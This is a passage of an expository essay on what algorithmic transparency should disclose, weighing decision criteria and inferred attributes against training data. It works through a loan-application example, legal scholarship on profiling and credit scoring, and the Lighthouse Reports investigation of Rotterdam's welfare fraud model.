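# What Algorithmic Transparency Should Reveal: Decision Criteria and Inferred Factors, or Training Data

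## What parts of an automated decision can be disclosed?

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people should be able to see what goes into the decisions that software makes or helps to make. Software now scores loan applicants, ranks job candidates, selects benefit claims for investigation and estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Official and corporate guidelines routinely endorse transparency. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), a review of research on algorithms in government, cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which no principle appeared more often than transparency.

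The agreement is more limited than it appears. *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025), a paper on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledges that "algorithmic transparency" has no universally accepted definition. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven meanings of transparency, including plain-language notices about consumer data, documentation that lets another laboratory reproduce a result, and explanations of how a system works. They complain that policymakers and engineers misunderstand each other because they use one word for all of these.

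An automated decision has many parts, and a person can know one of them thoroughly while knowing nothing about the others. The decision on a single loan application includes most of these parts.

### One loan application

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, uses the example of software that helps a bank decide who gets a personal loan. His account begins before there are any data, when someone has to define the problem. The bank might want to know who will repay in full, or who will be profitable even after a few late payments, and models built to answer these two questions could rank the same applicants differently. Disclosure at this stage would tell applicants whether the bank uses software to score them, what the software is for and who is responsible for it.

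Next, developers collect training data, the past examples from which they will build the model. Here, these are records of what the bank knew about earlier borrowers at the time and whether they repaid. The decision subject, meaning the person about whom the system makes or informs a decision, usually does not appear in them. Diakopoulos, in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2016), suggests that an organisation could disclose how accurate, complete and recent such data are, how well they represent the population, and who labelled them and how. An outsider could then judge whether the bank had learned from a fair sample of borrowers. The sample will almost always have a gap, since a bank rarely finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Publishing the records themselves would expose the customers they describe. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*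 (2019), a data management paper, acknowledges this tension with privacy and instead emphasises a dataset's statistical properties, the method that produced it, and evidence that it suits its intended use.

The developers then run a learning procedure over the records to produce a model, which turns facts about a person into a prediction. The model may be a short formula or something far more complex. The bank could disclose the type of model, the tools and assumptions behind it, and how it performed in tests, so that a reader could judge how far to trust it. Diakopoulos thinks that publishing source code, which is what transparency means on a narrow reading, would be overkill in most cases. Source code may also reveal little about a trained model, because it can be a standard package that any lender could download. One bank's model then differs from another's in the numbers that training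 produced.

The applicant then fills in a form with her income, employer, address and debts, and the bank adds a file from a credit bureau and, if she agrees, her recent account transactions. These facts are the input data. The bank could disclose them by giving her a copy, which she could check for errors. Mei and colleagues treat transparency about training data separately from transparency about the handling of a user's own data. The distinction matters here because correcting a mistake in her income may change her result the same day, while correcting one stranger's old record in the training data would almost certainly not affect it. Her own record may later become training data for the next model, once she has repaid a loan or defaulted on it.

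The software may also derive facts about the applicant that nobody supplied, known as inferred attributes, from the input data. Monthly transfers to a letting agent suggest that she rents. A salary that arrives at odd intervals suggests insecure work, and a sudden change in spending might suggest a separation or a baby. She can check a recorded fact, such as a missed payment, against a document, but an inferred attribute is a guess that can be wrong even when every record behind it is right. To disclose these attributes, the bank would list each one with the value the system assigned to her, the data it used and its degree of confidence.

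A list of the factors a system infers may not exist unless somebody designs the system to keep one. Diakopoulos imagines a government program that computes a variable corresponding to race, uses it in a later step and never saves it. The US Freedom of Information Act does not require agencies to create documents, so a request under it could not reveal that variable.

A model's factors, which machine-learning papers call "features", are the recorded and inferred facts it uses. A bank may hold many facts about an applicant that its model does not use, so she cannot learn from a copy of her file which ones counted. In a simple scoring model, each factor has a weight, which is either the number the formula multiplies it by or the points it earns. A list of factors and weights would show her what counts, in which direction and how heavily. Organisations can release this list without releasing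 the rest of the system. Diakopoulos describes a freedom-of-information case, decided in 1992, in which the US Federal Highway Administration had to disclose how it weighted the factors in its safety ratings for carriers. Engineers also use "weights" to mean the internal settings of a neural network. There are often enormous numbers of these, and as a rule none of them corresponds to a single fact about the applicant.

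A weight in a scoring formula is the same for everyone, while a factor's influence is how much it changed a particular result. A heavy penalty for missed payments takes nothing off the score of an applicant who has never missed one, but a lightly weighted factor can lead to a rejection if the applicant's value on it is extreme. An applicant needs the weights to learn what the system looks at, and the influence of each factor to learn what decided her own case.

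The model's output is a score that estimates the risk that the applicant will default. This score is also an inferred attribute, and her loan depends on it. The bank compares it with a cut-off that its staff chose. Diakopoulos points out that reducing one type of error in a classification system increases the other. A bank that wants fewer defaults, for example, will refuse more people who would have repaid. He regards the balance between the two types of error as a value judgment. Disclosing the score and the cut-off would show the applicant how close she came to approval. Disclosing error rates would show everyone else who is harmed by the mistakes. Factors, weights and cut-offs together make up the decision criteria.

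The bank can also disclose whether the decision was made by an officer or was fully automated. In Cheon's version, a bank officer uses the algorithm to judge whether the applicant is eligible, while in a fully automated version the software issues the refusal. If an officer was involved, the bank can disclose whether the officer could override the score, so that the applicant knows whom to ask for a second look.

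Finally she receives a letter. It may give principal reasons, a short list of factors that the bank presents as the main causes of the refusal, such as "length of credit history". These reasons address most directly why she was refused, but a person or a second program has to compose them separately, so they can be wrong about the decision. A stated reason is faithful if it matches what produced the output. Mei and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, give two signs that an explanation is unfaithful: it does not fit the decision, or it differs from the explanation given in a similar case with a similar result.

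### Description, justification and accountability

All of these disclosures describe how a decision was made. Suppose a full disclosure tells the applicant that her postcode counted against her, how much weight it carried, and that her score would have cleared the cut-off without it. She now knows how the bank reached its refusal, but not whether a bank ought to hold a postcode against anyone. To settle that, she would need a justification, an argument that the decision criteria are acceptable. The bank might argue that the postcode predicts default, that no less objectionable factor predicts it equally well, and that the practice is lawful and fair. She might find this unconvincing, but it would at least address whether the bank should use postcodes.

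Describing how a decision was made is different from justifying it. A bank's full and truthful description of a criterion may show that the criterion is indefensible. A refusal may also be right for reasons that played no part in the model, for instance because the repayments would have left the applicant without money for rent.

Transparency is a means to accountability but does not guarantee it. Valderrama and colleagues, following the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, describe accountability as a relation in which an organisation explains its conduct to some forum, justifies that conduct and faces consequences if it has done wrong. A bank could publish its entire scoring formula and still not be accountable if no court, regulator or organised body of customers were able to act on it.

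Disclosure also does not remove every kind of opacity. The same review cites the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes deliberate secrecy, a reader's lack of technical skill, and complexity that exceeds human-scale reasoning. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) conclude that transparency measures need different targets for different kinds of opacity like these. Publication ends secrecy, but an applicant who cannot read a table of coefficients needs someone to explain it, and the bank's own staff may understand a sufficiently complex model no better than she does.

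### Where the phrase comes from

Valderrama and colleagues trace the phrase "algorithmic transparency" to a 2012 paper on Klout, a service that scored people's influence online, although writers often credit it to a 2016 article by Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska about algorithms in the news media. By January 2016, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Algorithmic transparency* (2016) had reported widespread calls for it, along with a warning from Julie Brill, a US Federal Trade Commissioner, that transparency towards the public would be hard to achieve. The underlying demand goes back to the 1970s, when automated consumer credit scoring came into use.

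Diakopoulos and Koliska defined algorithmic transparency as disclosure that enables interested parties to monitor, check, criticise or intervene. Their inventory of what an organisation might disclose came out of a workshop at Columbia University in spring 2015, attended by about 50 people from newsrooms and universities. In the Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos sorted the workshop's answers into four layers: the data, the model, the inferences and the interface through which readers see the disclosure. "Inferences" here means the system's outputs and their errors. In his fuller treatment, Diakopoulos classes the profile that a system infers about a person as data, so two people who agree that "the inferences" should be public may mean different things.

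### Four objects of disclosure

Cheon has proposed classifying transparency by what is made transparent, a scheme that fits the loan more closely. He presented it in *Transparency of What?*, a talk at the AI & Humanity Lab's *Philosophy of AI in Asia Workshop* in Hong Kong in March 2025. The talk addresses what kinds of explanation people need, a question he set aside for separate treatment in his published paper on explicability.

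| Form of transparency | What it discloses | In the loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The goals and uses of the algorithm | That the bank scores applicants, and for what purpose |
| Data | Sources, processing and quality of data | Where the borrower records came from; how the bank prepared them |
| Model | How the model functions | Factors, weights, type of formula |
| Decision | The rationale behind a decision | Why this applicant fell below the cut-off |

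The table's most useful feature is its separation of the model from the decision. Knowing how a scoring formula works in general differs from knowing why one person failed, much as a factor's weight in the formula differs from its influence on a single result. Cheon also places the methods of explainable AI, a branch of research that tries to make complex models intelligible, in these two rows. They aim to explain the model or the decision, so they don't answer questions about purpose and data.

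The scheme is less helpful for classifying inferred attributes. A guess that the applicant has insecure work is a product of processing, which would put it under data, but it may also be the main reason for her refusal, which would put it under decision. An organisation that promises "data transparency" could disclose every fact it collected and withhold every conclusion it drew without clearly breaking its promise. The data row also does not distinguish between records of past borrowers and the applicant's own file, though she would use them for different purposes.

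### Who is asking

Classifying what can be disclosed doesn't account for who will read it. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes and colleagues (2022) define transparency as existing when relevant and understandable information about some object is accessible to a target audience and sufficient for that audience's purpose. By that definition, the same document can make a bank transparent to an auditor but not to the applicant.

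The decision subject wants to know whether the refusal rests on a mistake, whether to contest it and what to do before applying again. A regulator looks at thousands of decisions and may be able to demand material that the bank would never publish. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) adds lawmakers, who need to understand automated decision systems to write workable rules for them. Cheon notes that regulators may also ask for explanations on behalf of the people affected by the decisions.

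Researchers are another audience. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic transparency?* defines transparency with them in mind: software that recommends or decides things should be open to their scrutiny. They can sometimes examine an algorithm without seeing its formula. Diakopoulos proposes a law that would require government agencies to run outsiders' test cases through their algorithms and return the results. Researchers could then submit two records that differ only in race to see whether race alone changed the outcome.

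The general public has to decide whether it finds a practice tolerable, and for that purpose Diakopoulos prefers disclosing overall results and benchmarks to disclosing code, much as car makers publish crash-test results but not their engineering. Disclosures aren't intended for competitors, but competitors can read whatever the public can, and companies cite them as a reason to disclose less. *Transparent to whom?*, by Kemper and Kolkman, concludes that no one can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine what they receive.

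Information disclosed to one audience is also hard to keep from others. In 2016 BuzzFeed News published a statistical investigation into match-fixing in professional tennis and disclosed its method in three tiers: a light article for most readers, a detailed methodology for the curious and annotated code for specialists. It withheld the players' names because the evidence did not prove that they had fixed matches. A group of Stanford undergraduates collected the original data again, matched it against the anonymised version and identified all 15 players.

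The dispute is about what the decision subject in particular should receive. The legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Mireille Hildebrandt have defended the view that she needs the factors, inferences and weights that produced her result, and that learning which data exist or were used to train the model helps her little. Some opponents think nobody can judge a model without knowing the data behind it. Others think that even a complete set of criteria would not give her the explanation or justification she is owed.

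## Why would people need the criteria and inferences more than the data?

European data protection law, which took shape between the 1970s and the early 1990s, limits what organisations may collect and lets people see and correct the data held about them. In the late 2000s, some legal scholars began to argue that these rights miss much of what matters once organisations mine data for patterns. Someone may read her whole file, find every entry correct and still not know why a company treats her as it does.

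Mireille Hildebrandt argues that people should have access to the profiles that may affect them, in addition to their data. A group profile, in her sense, is a pattern that software finds in many people's records, for example that applicants with a certain mix of income, neighbourhood and credit history tend to default. An organisation then applies the pattern to anyone who matches it. Because the pattern often comes from other people's records, a person who matches it will not find it in her own file.

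One of her examples is a smoker whose online behaviour matches a profile that gives a 67% chance that she is about to quit. A second profile gives an 80% chance that she will keep smoking if free cigarettes arrive with her groceries and she sees news items linking smoking to less dementia. A tobacco company could use both profiles to influence her, and she would not learn of this risk from a copy of her browsing history.

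Hildebrandt (2013), in *Profile Transparency by Design*, connects this to due process, which she understands broadly as a real ability to challenge decisions that matter greatly to one's life. People can't challenge a decision unless they know about it and can foresee its effects, so they need some of the profiler's knowledge. Hildebrandt (2012), in *The Dawn of a Critical Transparency Right for the Profiling Era*, considered the right to be informed about the potential consequences of being profiled the most revolutionary change in the draft of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. She ranked it above the better-known right to be forgotten.

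### From collecting data to making decisions

In *On decision transparency*, from the same volume, Bert-Jaap Koops (2013) also argues for paying less attention to how organisations collect data and more to the decisions they make with them. He cites an estimate that the average Dutch citizen appears in 250 to 500 databases, and admits that he, a privacy scholar, has no idea what such databases hold about him. A right to correct errors works for a misspelled name, but it is of little use against a conclusion that software has drawn from incomplete records or from records taken out of context. Nor does it address false positives, where a model wrongly flags someone.

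Koops describes the kind of transparency this requires using distinctions from David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting. Transparency runs "upwards" when the powerful can observe those below them, and "downwards" when the ruled can observe their rulers. Koops thinks organisations can now see far more of people than people can see of organisations. He would correct this by helping people obscure their data and by increasing downwards transparency.

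Heald also distinguishes event transparency from process transparency. An event is an input, an output or an end result, and a process is how an organisation gets from one to another. Koops says that data protection law focuses on process and neglects the outcome, by which he usually means the decision about a particular person. For a loan applicant, process transparency might be a notice explaining that the bank uses credit bureau files and scoring software. Outcome transparency would tell her which data led to her refusal and how.

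Heald's distinction does not fit Koops's purpose perfectly. A copy of the applicant's input data would count as event transparency on Heald's definition, and a scoring formula looks more like process. Koops wants people to understand the part of the process that accounts for one result, or "which data were used in which ways".

Heald also distinguishes nominal from effective transparency. Transparency is nominal if an organisation looks open by some measure, and effective only if there are "receptors" who can process, digest and use the information. Heald calls it a "transparency illusion" when nominal transparency rises but effective transparency does not. Koops believes data protection law runs a substantial risk of producing this illusion. His main example is privacy policies, which lawyers write for other lawyers and hardly anyone else reads.

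Koops illustrates decision transparency with a street festival that a head of state will visit. A Greek restaurant owner applies for a licence to sell food outside, and the municipality refuses. It tells him only that his restaurant is within a kilometre of the visitor's route and that its risk assessment marks him as a security risk. Koops says the owner needs to know which data and which "weight factors" were responsible. Suppose the municipality works backwards through its system and finds that a twenty-year-old conviction for drug possession was decisive. The owner can then argue on appeal that the conviction does not make him a danger to a visiting head of state. Koops also suggests building such systems to mark what proportion of the outcome came from each data source, which would measure each source's influence and not just its weight.

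Koops quotes Ronald Leenes, who wrote in 2008 that people subject to automated decisions need transparency about "the relevant data and the rules (heuristics) used to draw the inferences". With both, they could check whether an inference is valid and perhaps remedy an unjust judgment. Leenes does not suggest that either could replace the other.

### Scores, factors and reasonable inferences

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, observe that US law lets consumers dispute items in their credit history but does not make credit bureaus reveal how they convert a history into a score. Consumers can obtain four "key factors", in phrases such as "too many revolving accounts", but the same phrases are common among people with high scores. The law also does not require scorers to say how much a factor mattered, so a consumer can't tell whether paying off a debt sixty days overdue would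 raise her score.

Citron and Pasquale divide scoring into four stages and attach different rights to each. When a firm gathers data about people, they should be able to inspect and correct the data and learn who supplied it. The calculation of the score should ideally be public, though some trade secrets may justify a closed review. When a firm passes a score on, it should notify the person scored. They propose licences and audits for the use of scores in sensitive settings such as employment, insurance and health care.

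They also propose two tools for individuals. An audit trail would record the correlations and inferences a system made to produce a score, so that someone could challenge a mistaken one. Interactive modelling would let a consumer change facts in her credit history and see how her score changes. They imagine a consumer with a bill thirty days overdue, who could take out an expensive payday loan now or pay from overtime wages in forty days. If letting the bill run to sixty days would lower her score by 100 points, the loan might be worth it, but if it would lower it by only five, she should probably wait. Bureaus cannot always predict how they will score an action in future, but they could use old versions of the software to show how it would have affected the score on, say, three past dates. A tool like this helps people plan even when they have no decision to dispute.

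The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which a civil society coalition launched in Brussels, begin with people's right to know the basis of any AI decision that concerns them, including "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome". Training data are not on that list. A separate obligation requires institutions to establish where data came from and assure their quality and relevance, but the guidelines do not say that individuals may inspect the data themselves.

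Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) make the most demanding proposal, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argue that European law gives people some control over how organisations collect data about them but very little over how organisations evaluate them. Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk inferences". An inference would qualify if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to, or if an organisation uses it for an important decision and it is hard to verify because it is a prediction or an opinion. They leave open whether the law should eventually require both conditions, but think this might set the bar too high.

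Before using such inferences at scale, the data controller, meaning the organisation responsible for the processing, would have to show:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for drawing the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or the type of decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Under the proposal, a lender that judged creditworthiness by how people click on web pages would have to justify using clicks, justify their relevance to lending, and then produce evidence that the method works. It would also have to tell people about surprising links like this one and about any heavy reliance on proxies for sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. Because the lender must justify its use of clicks as well as describe it, the proposal goes well beyond publishing factors and weights. A German credit-scoring rule,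 in force from 2010 and since replaced, is a partial precedent. It required scientifically sound methods and barred predictions based solely on a person's address.

People could also challenge an inference after the controller had drawn it. If a system wrongly concludes that Jessie owns her home, she can send proof, and the company has its own reasons to correct the mistake. If it predicts that Jade will default within five years, no document can refute the prediction, but she can object that the source data are irrelevant or incomplete, or that the method is unreliable. The controller would have to engage with her objection but could keep both the inference and the decision, since Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want to take decisions away from private decision-makers.

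### The argument in premises

These authors want different remedies, but their texts support a common argument:

1. The harm comes from the decision, more than from the collection of data.
2. The same data can support many different decisions.
3. A person can contest a decision only if she knows what the organisation concluded about her and how it counted.
4. Organisations should therefore disclose their decision criteria, and the inferences they drew, to the people they judge.

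For loans, jobs and licences, the harm comes mostly from the decision. A bank could hold a wrong guess about someone for years without hurting her if it never shared the guess or acted on it. Wachter and Mittelstadt likewise see the problem less in the collection of data than in what organisations infer from it and decide as a result.

Some harms occur without any decision, though. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, Ohm (2021) praises an article by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, who suggests that an inference can itself be a harm. A correct guess that someone is pregnant or gay may harm them as soon as another person learns of it. Wachter and Mittelstadt allow for this by covering inferences that invade privacy even when no important decision follows. Recorded facts can cause the same harm. Citron and Pasquale report that data brokers sell lists of rape victims and of people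 with AIDS, and someone on such a list has reason to object to the data whether or not a company scores them.

Policing is another difficult case. Koops describes cameras that read number plates and flag cars whose movements fit the profile of a drug trader. Officers may then stop a driver repeatedly under the pretext of traffic checks. A flag from an old murder inquiry may also spread to other police databases without the reason detectives dropped the lead. There may be no single decision for the police to disclose. Koops proposes labelling the data so that people can trace them from one database to the next, which is a form of transparency about data. The premise is easier to defend if limited to the claim that much of the harm comes from what organisations conclude about people and do as a result.

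Credit scoring provides good evidence that the same data can support many decisions. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against CompuCredit, a card company that had reduced customers' credit using an undisclosed behavioural model. According to Citron and Pasquale, the model penalised people for using their cards for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. A customer could see the payment to the counsellor on her statement, but she couldn't see that the company treated it as a sign of risk. Another lender might have ignored the payment or even taken it as a sign of stability.

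Data can still be informative. A list of the data a lender holds shows what it could have used, and may reveal that it has bought someone's shopping history. The premise is also much stronger for input data than for training data. An applicant's file is compatible with almost any scoring formula, whereas training data helped to produce the formula the bank uses. The CompuCredit case does not show whether outsiders could learn much about the formula from the training data.

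The restaurant owner's case supports the view that a person can contest only what was concluded about them and how it counted. When he knows only that he is a "security risk", he can deny it but has no particular claim to rebut. Once he learns that the old conviction counted, he has something specific to dispute.

"Only" is too strong, however, because the conviction might belong to another man with the same name. In that case he needs to see the record, and he can win his appeal without learning how much weight it carried. Leenes's formula allows for this by including the data, as does the first stage of Citron and Pasquale's scheme. Privacy International's *We should know all our data and profiles* likewise calls for access to both data and profiles. Some challenges require no disclosure to the individual. Citron and Pasquale would let the Federal Trade Commission run hypothetical cases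 through a scoring system to look for patterns tied to race or gender. Such tests could expose discrimination that no applicant could detect from her own result, however well the lender explained it.

Knowing the criteria may also not be enough to challenge a decision. The restaurant owner's appeal depends on a view about which facts ought to count as security risks, which the weights cannot provide. For this reason, Wachter and Mittelstadt want data controllers to justify their inferences, and theorists of explanation dispute whether a list of factors explains a decision at all.

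Even weakened in these ways, the premises make a good case for giving the person affected by a decision the criteria, the inferences and her own input data. They make a fair case that a description of the training data would help her less, since she could rarely use it to dispute her own result. They do not show that nobody should see the training data. Citron and Pasquale want the Federal Trade Commission to examine the datasets that scoring systems mine. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require controllers to show that their data are reliable, but do not propose giving individuals rights over other people's data.

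### Who could use the criteria?

One objection is that most people could do nothing with a scoring formula. Koops concedes much of this. He doubts that anyone can explain profiling in ordinary language clearly enough for non-experts, and suspects that data protection authorities would often not understand it either. The Public Voice also accepts, in its *Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but it insists that an explanation must still be possible. González Fuster (2018), in *Transparency as translation in data protection*, is somewhat ironic about the hope that people might directly perceive and understand what happens to their data.

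Even a readable disclosure leaves the individual with a lot of work. She has to notice that software judged her, ask for the criteria, study them and argue with an organisation that has more time and more lawyers. Koops points out that people very rarely use their existing right to ask for their data. Someone who can't keep track of what 500 databases hold about her will hardly keep track of 500 sets of criteria.

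The first of Koops's two answers is to make organisations deliver the information without waiting for a request. He suggests that every advertisement chosen by profiling should carry a "profiling flag", which a user could click to see which of her data and which group profiles had triggered it. Users would no longer have to ask for the information, but they would still have to understand it. Koops acknowledges that on a shared computer the flag could also reveal one person's browsing to the rest of the household.

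Koops's other answer, which draws on Heald's idea of receptors, is that the reader of a disclosure need not be the person the decision affects. The reader could be a privacy group, a consumer association, a sectoral regulator or a public audit office. Koops cites experimental research on telecommunications which suggests that detailed information for a few knowledgeable users may improve services more than superficial information for everyone. He also points to volunteers who examined the doctoral dissertation of the German minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg online and by June 2011 had identified 1,218 plagiarised fragments from 135 sources. Citron and Pasquale propose a similar approach for confidential systems, in which neutral experts would inspect the audit trail and check a score for mistaken inferences or illegitimate characteristics.

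This reply is convincing for faults that affect many people. A consumer association that finds one bad factor in a scoring formula can help every customer the factor penalised, including those who never complained. The reply is less convincing for faults in a single case. Koops acknowledges that periodic audits may give an individual too little redress or come too late. The zu Guttenberg volunteers were working on a published text by a famous politician, and few people will volunteer to investigate why a stranger was refused a loan.

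Another weakness of transparency is that investigating an automated system requires enough motivated experts, as Hoepman (2018) points out in *Transparency is the perfect cover-up (if the sun does not shine)*. Even if a law obliges a bank to publish its criteria, someone still has to pay experts to read them. Vedder (2018) is more pessimistic in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough*, arguing that transparency does not effectively address a large part of the social problems that machine learning brings.

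Relying on intermediaries also changes the comparison between criteria and data. Much of the case for preferring criteria depends on what a refused applicant can do with them, such as correct a mistaken inference, appeal or plan her next application. But a statistician at a consumer association may want to know whether the bank's past borrowers resemble its current applicants, and for that she would need information about the training data.

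## What does disclosing training data show, and what does it miss?

The computer scientists Julia Stoyanovich and Bill Howe would start with the training data. In *Follow the Data! Algorithmic Transparency Starts with Data Transparency* (New America, 2018), they argue that an algorithmic process cannot be meaningfully transparent unless its data is too. New York City had recently passed a law creating a task force on its agencies' automated decision systems, and they wanted any rules that followed to cover data as well as algorithms.

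They argue that the same learning procedure can make different predictions and different kinds of mistakes when trained on different datasets. They conclude that without the training data, "it is impossible to know how an algorithm would actually behave".

Nobody can tell how a learning procedure will score people without knowing its training data, but anyone who has the finished model can enter an invented applicant and see the score. The training data can help explain why the model behaves as it does and where its predictions deserve less trust. Stoyanovich and Howe give the example of predictive policing. If police have long concentrated on poor and mostly African-American neighbourhoods, a model that learns from their records will rate those neighbourhoods as high-risk. Someone testing the model would see the ratings, but would need to know how police collected the records to tell whether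 crime is more common there or police simply recorded more of it.

Stoyanovich and Howe apply the same reasoning to systems that involve no machine learning. The VI-SPDAT is a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which agencies use to decide which homeless people get services first. They say nobody can interpret the score without knowing the conditions in which the agency collected the answers. For instance, a person might admit drug use to a trusted caseworker but not to a stranger. This example, however, concerns input data about the person being scored, not training data.

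They do not want agencies to publish everything, both because of privacy and because they think raw data are usually not enough to show whether a dataset suits a particular use. An agency that cannot release its data would publish summaries of the statistical properties that help people interpret its decisions, using methods that protect the individuals in the records. It could also release synthetic data, artificial records that reproduce some patterns of the real ones. In either case, it would describe how it collected and prepared the data, including its assumptions, its rules for including people and any known sources of bias.

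A description of how the data were prepared matters because ordinary cleaning can distort a dataset. Records on homeless people often have missing values, and an analyst may delete the incomplete ones. If people who sleep rough have more gaps in their files than people in shelters, the cleaned dataset will under-represent rough sleepers, and nobody could tell from the finished table. Stoyanovich and Howe want agencies to track such changes as they make them, which requires systems designed to do so from the start.

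They also think data transparency would help the individual. Suppose a system gives a woman a score of 42. She can't tell from the number why she got it, how she compares with others or how to improve it. An explanation might have to include a summary of other people's data, such as which groups receive higher scores. Stoyanovich and the legal scholar Ellen Goodman had made a related point about rankings. But such a summary mainly helps the woman see how she compares. To learn why she scored 42 and how to raise her score, she needs to know the factors behind it.

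### What variables and weights leave out

Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, criticises the common proposal to disclose a model's variables and weights. He accepts that this would expose a model that uses race, gender or religion directly, but argues that readers could still misjudge whether the model discriminates. They could miss discrimination when a neutral-looking variable stands in for a prohibited one, because the variable's weight does not show how closely the two are correlated. Developers also sometimes include a prohibited characteristic to correct for bias in the training data, so readers could mistake a weight on gender for discrimination when it makes the model more accurate for women.

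Weights can also be a poor guide once conditions have changed. Some observers blame the multi-billion-dollar failure of Zillow's algorithmic house-buying business on the pandemic, which made the property market behave differently than it had in the past. A list of the model's weights would not have revealed this risk, but the dates of its training data might have. Yoo adds that more data of the same kind would not solve this problem. AI weather models, for example, may struggle with rare extreme events because the historical record contains few of them. He therefore wants developers to disclose the source, scope and quality of their training data, and the correlations within them.

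Yoo does not think disclosing the data would be enough either. He also wants to know how developers tested a system. He uses the analogy of seat belts that passed a crash test but failed when testers moved the weight, which changed the angle of strain on the anchors. Someone who knows only that a product passed cannot tell which conditions the test covered.

He also asks for evaluation after release, because some problems appear only when a system interacts with other systems. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology, designed to reach men and women equally. The advertising platform showed it to more men than women, because other advertisers bid more to reach women. Neither the platform's training data nor its weights would have revealed this, so the example counts equally against starting with the data and starting with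 the criteria.

Yoo acknowledges that copyright, privacy and computer-access law may limit what developers can release about their data. Training sets are also so large that a person can hardly judge their quality without software. Most of his examples concern how a system behaves over many cases, which matters more to a regulator than to an applicant who was refused.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

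Outsiders rarely have access to enough of a government model to compare what each part reveals. One exception is the model Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, examined it with WIRED. The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year, the city investigated on average about 1,000 recipients, those with the highest scores. Some had to produce bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

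The model used 315 variables and 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine questions, such as whether the person is female, and assigns a value based on the answers. Each new tree is built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the model combines their values into a risk score between 0 and 1.

In response to a freedom-of-information request, the city released the source code, the list of variables with their relative importance, and its evaluations of the model's performance. It later released the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent histograms of each variable's distribution. When the journalists inspected the code behind the histograms, they found training records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had sent them by mistake. Lighthouse Reports had contacted dozens of cities, and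 no other gave it this much access. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) also describes most municipalities as less forthcoming.

The variable names alone were enough to raise suspicion, though Yoo is right that a list can hide proxies. The variables included caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as comments on recipients' appearance. About 20 concerned language, which the journalists considered the strongest proxy for ethnicity in the model. The Rotterdam Court of Audit had already analyzed the variables and warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to unwanted discrimination. According to the city's importance figures, age had the largest impact, nearly three times that of the next variable.

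Access to the model itself let the journalists measure how much each characteristic changed people's scores. They made copies of the dataset, changed one characteristic for everyone and ran the copies through the model. When they gave everyone poor Dutch, the model flagged nearly 2.22 times as many people as when they gave everyone good Dutch. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. The model was more than five times as likely to flag people when the data described them all as migrant mothers as when it described them all as single Dutch men.

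The journalists drew realistic people for these tests from the leaked records. Invented people might have worked, but the journalists would have had to make them plausible. The team found more than 130 dependencies between variables, partly by studying the records. For instance, a person with two children must also count as a parent.

The training data also revealed a weakness that no one could have seen in the model alone. People under 27 made up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. The model gave young people higher scores based on these few examples, which made it more likely that it had picked up a chance pattern. Recognizing the problem required disclosure of both the model and the training data, because the shortage of young people would have been a minor flaw if age had hardly affected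 the scores.

The journalists may not have needed the leak to find it. They could have counted the young people using public statistics on welfare recipients and a histogram of ages in the training data, which the city had released deliberately. This supports Stoyanovich and Howe's claim that a good summary can often replace raw data.

The evidence for synthetic data is more mixed. Lighthouse Reports generated a synthetic dataset that closely resembled the leaked records, with a quality score of 85.58%, and repeated its tests on it. Most results were similar, but the model flagged women more often than men in the real records and men slightly more often in the synthetic ones. When the journalists changed only gender, both datasets showed a penalty for being female. A watchdog with only the synthetic data could have found the penalty but would have been wrong about which sex the model flagged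 more often.

Even the real records did not show how each person had come to be included. Internal documents showed that around half of the people in the training data were labeled as having broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had found some of the people in the training data through random checks and others through anonymous tips or investigations of particular groups. If tips uncovered more violations than group investigations did, and more tips were about women than men, the model would associate women with violations even if men broke the rules just as often. To detect this, an outsider would need the account of collection methods that Stoyanovich and Howe ask for.

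The city also withheld the labels that recorded whether each person had broken the rules. Without them, the journalists could not check whether the women the model flagged had broken the rules more often than the men, or whether it wrongly flagged women more often. Even the labels would not have separated deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, since the city used the same one for both.

Some of the most damaging evidence came from the city's own evaluation, which showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a graph of its performance, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's code also included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. These findings support Yoo's demand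 for disclosures about testing. They would also have been easier for a welfare recipient to understand than 500 decision trees or a table of training records.

### Explaining training data to lay people

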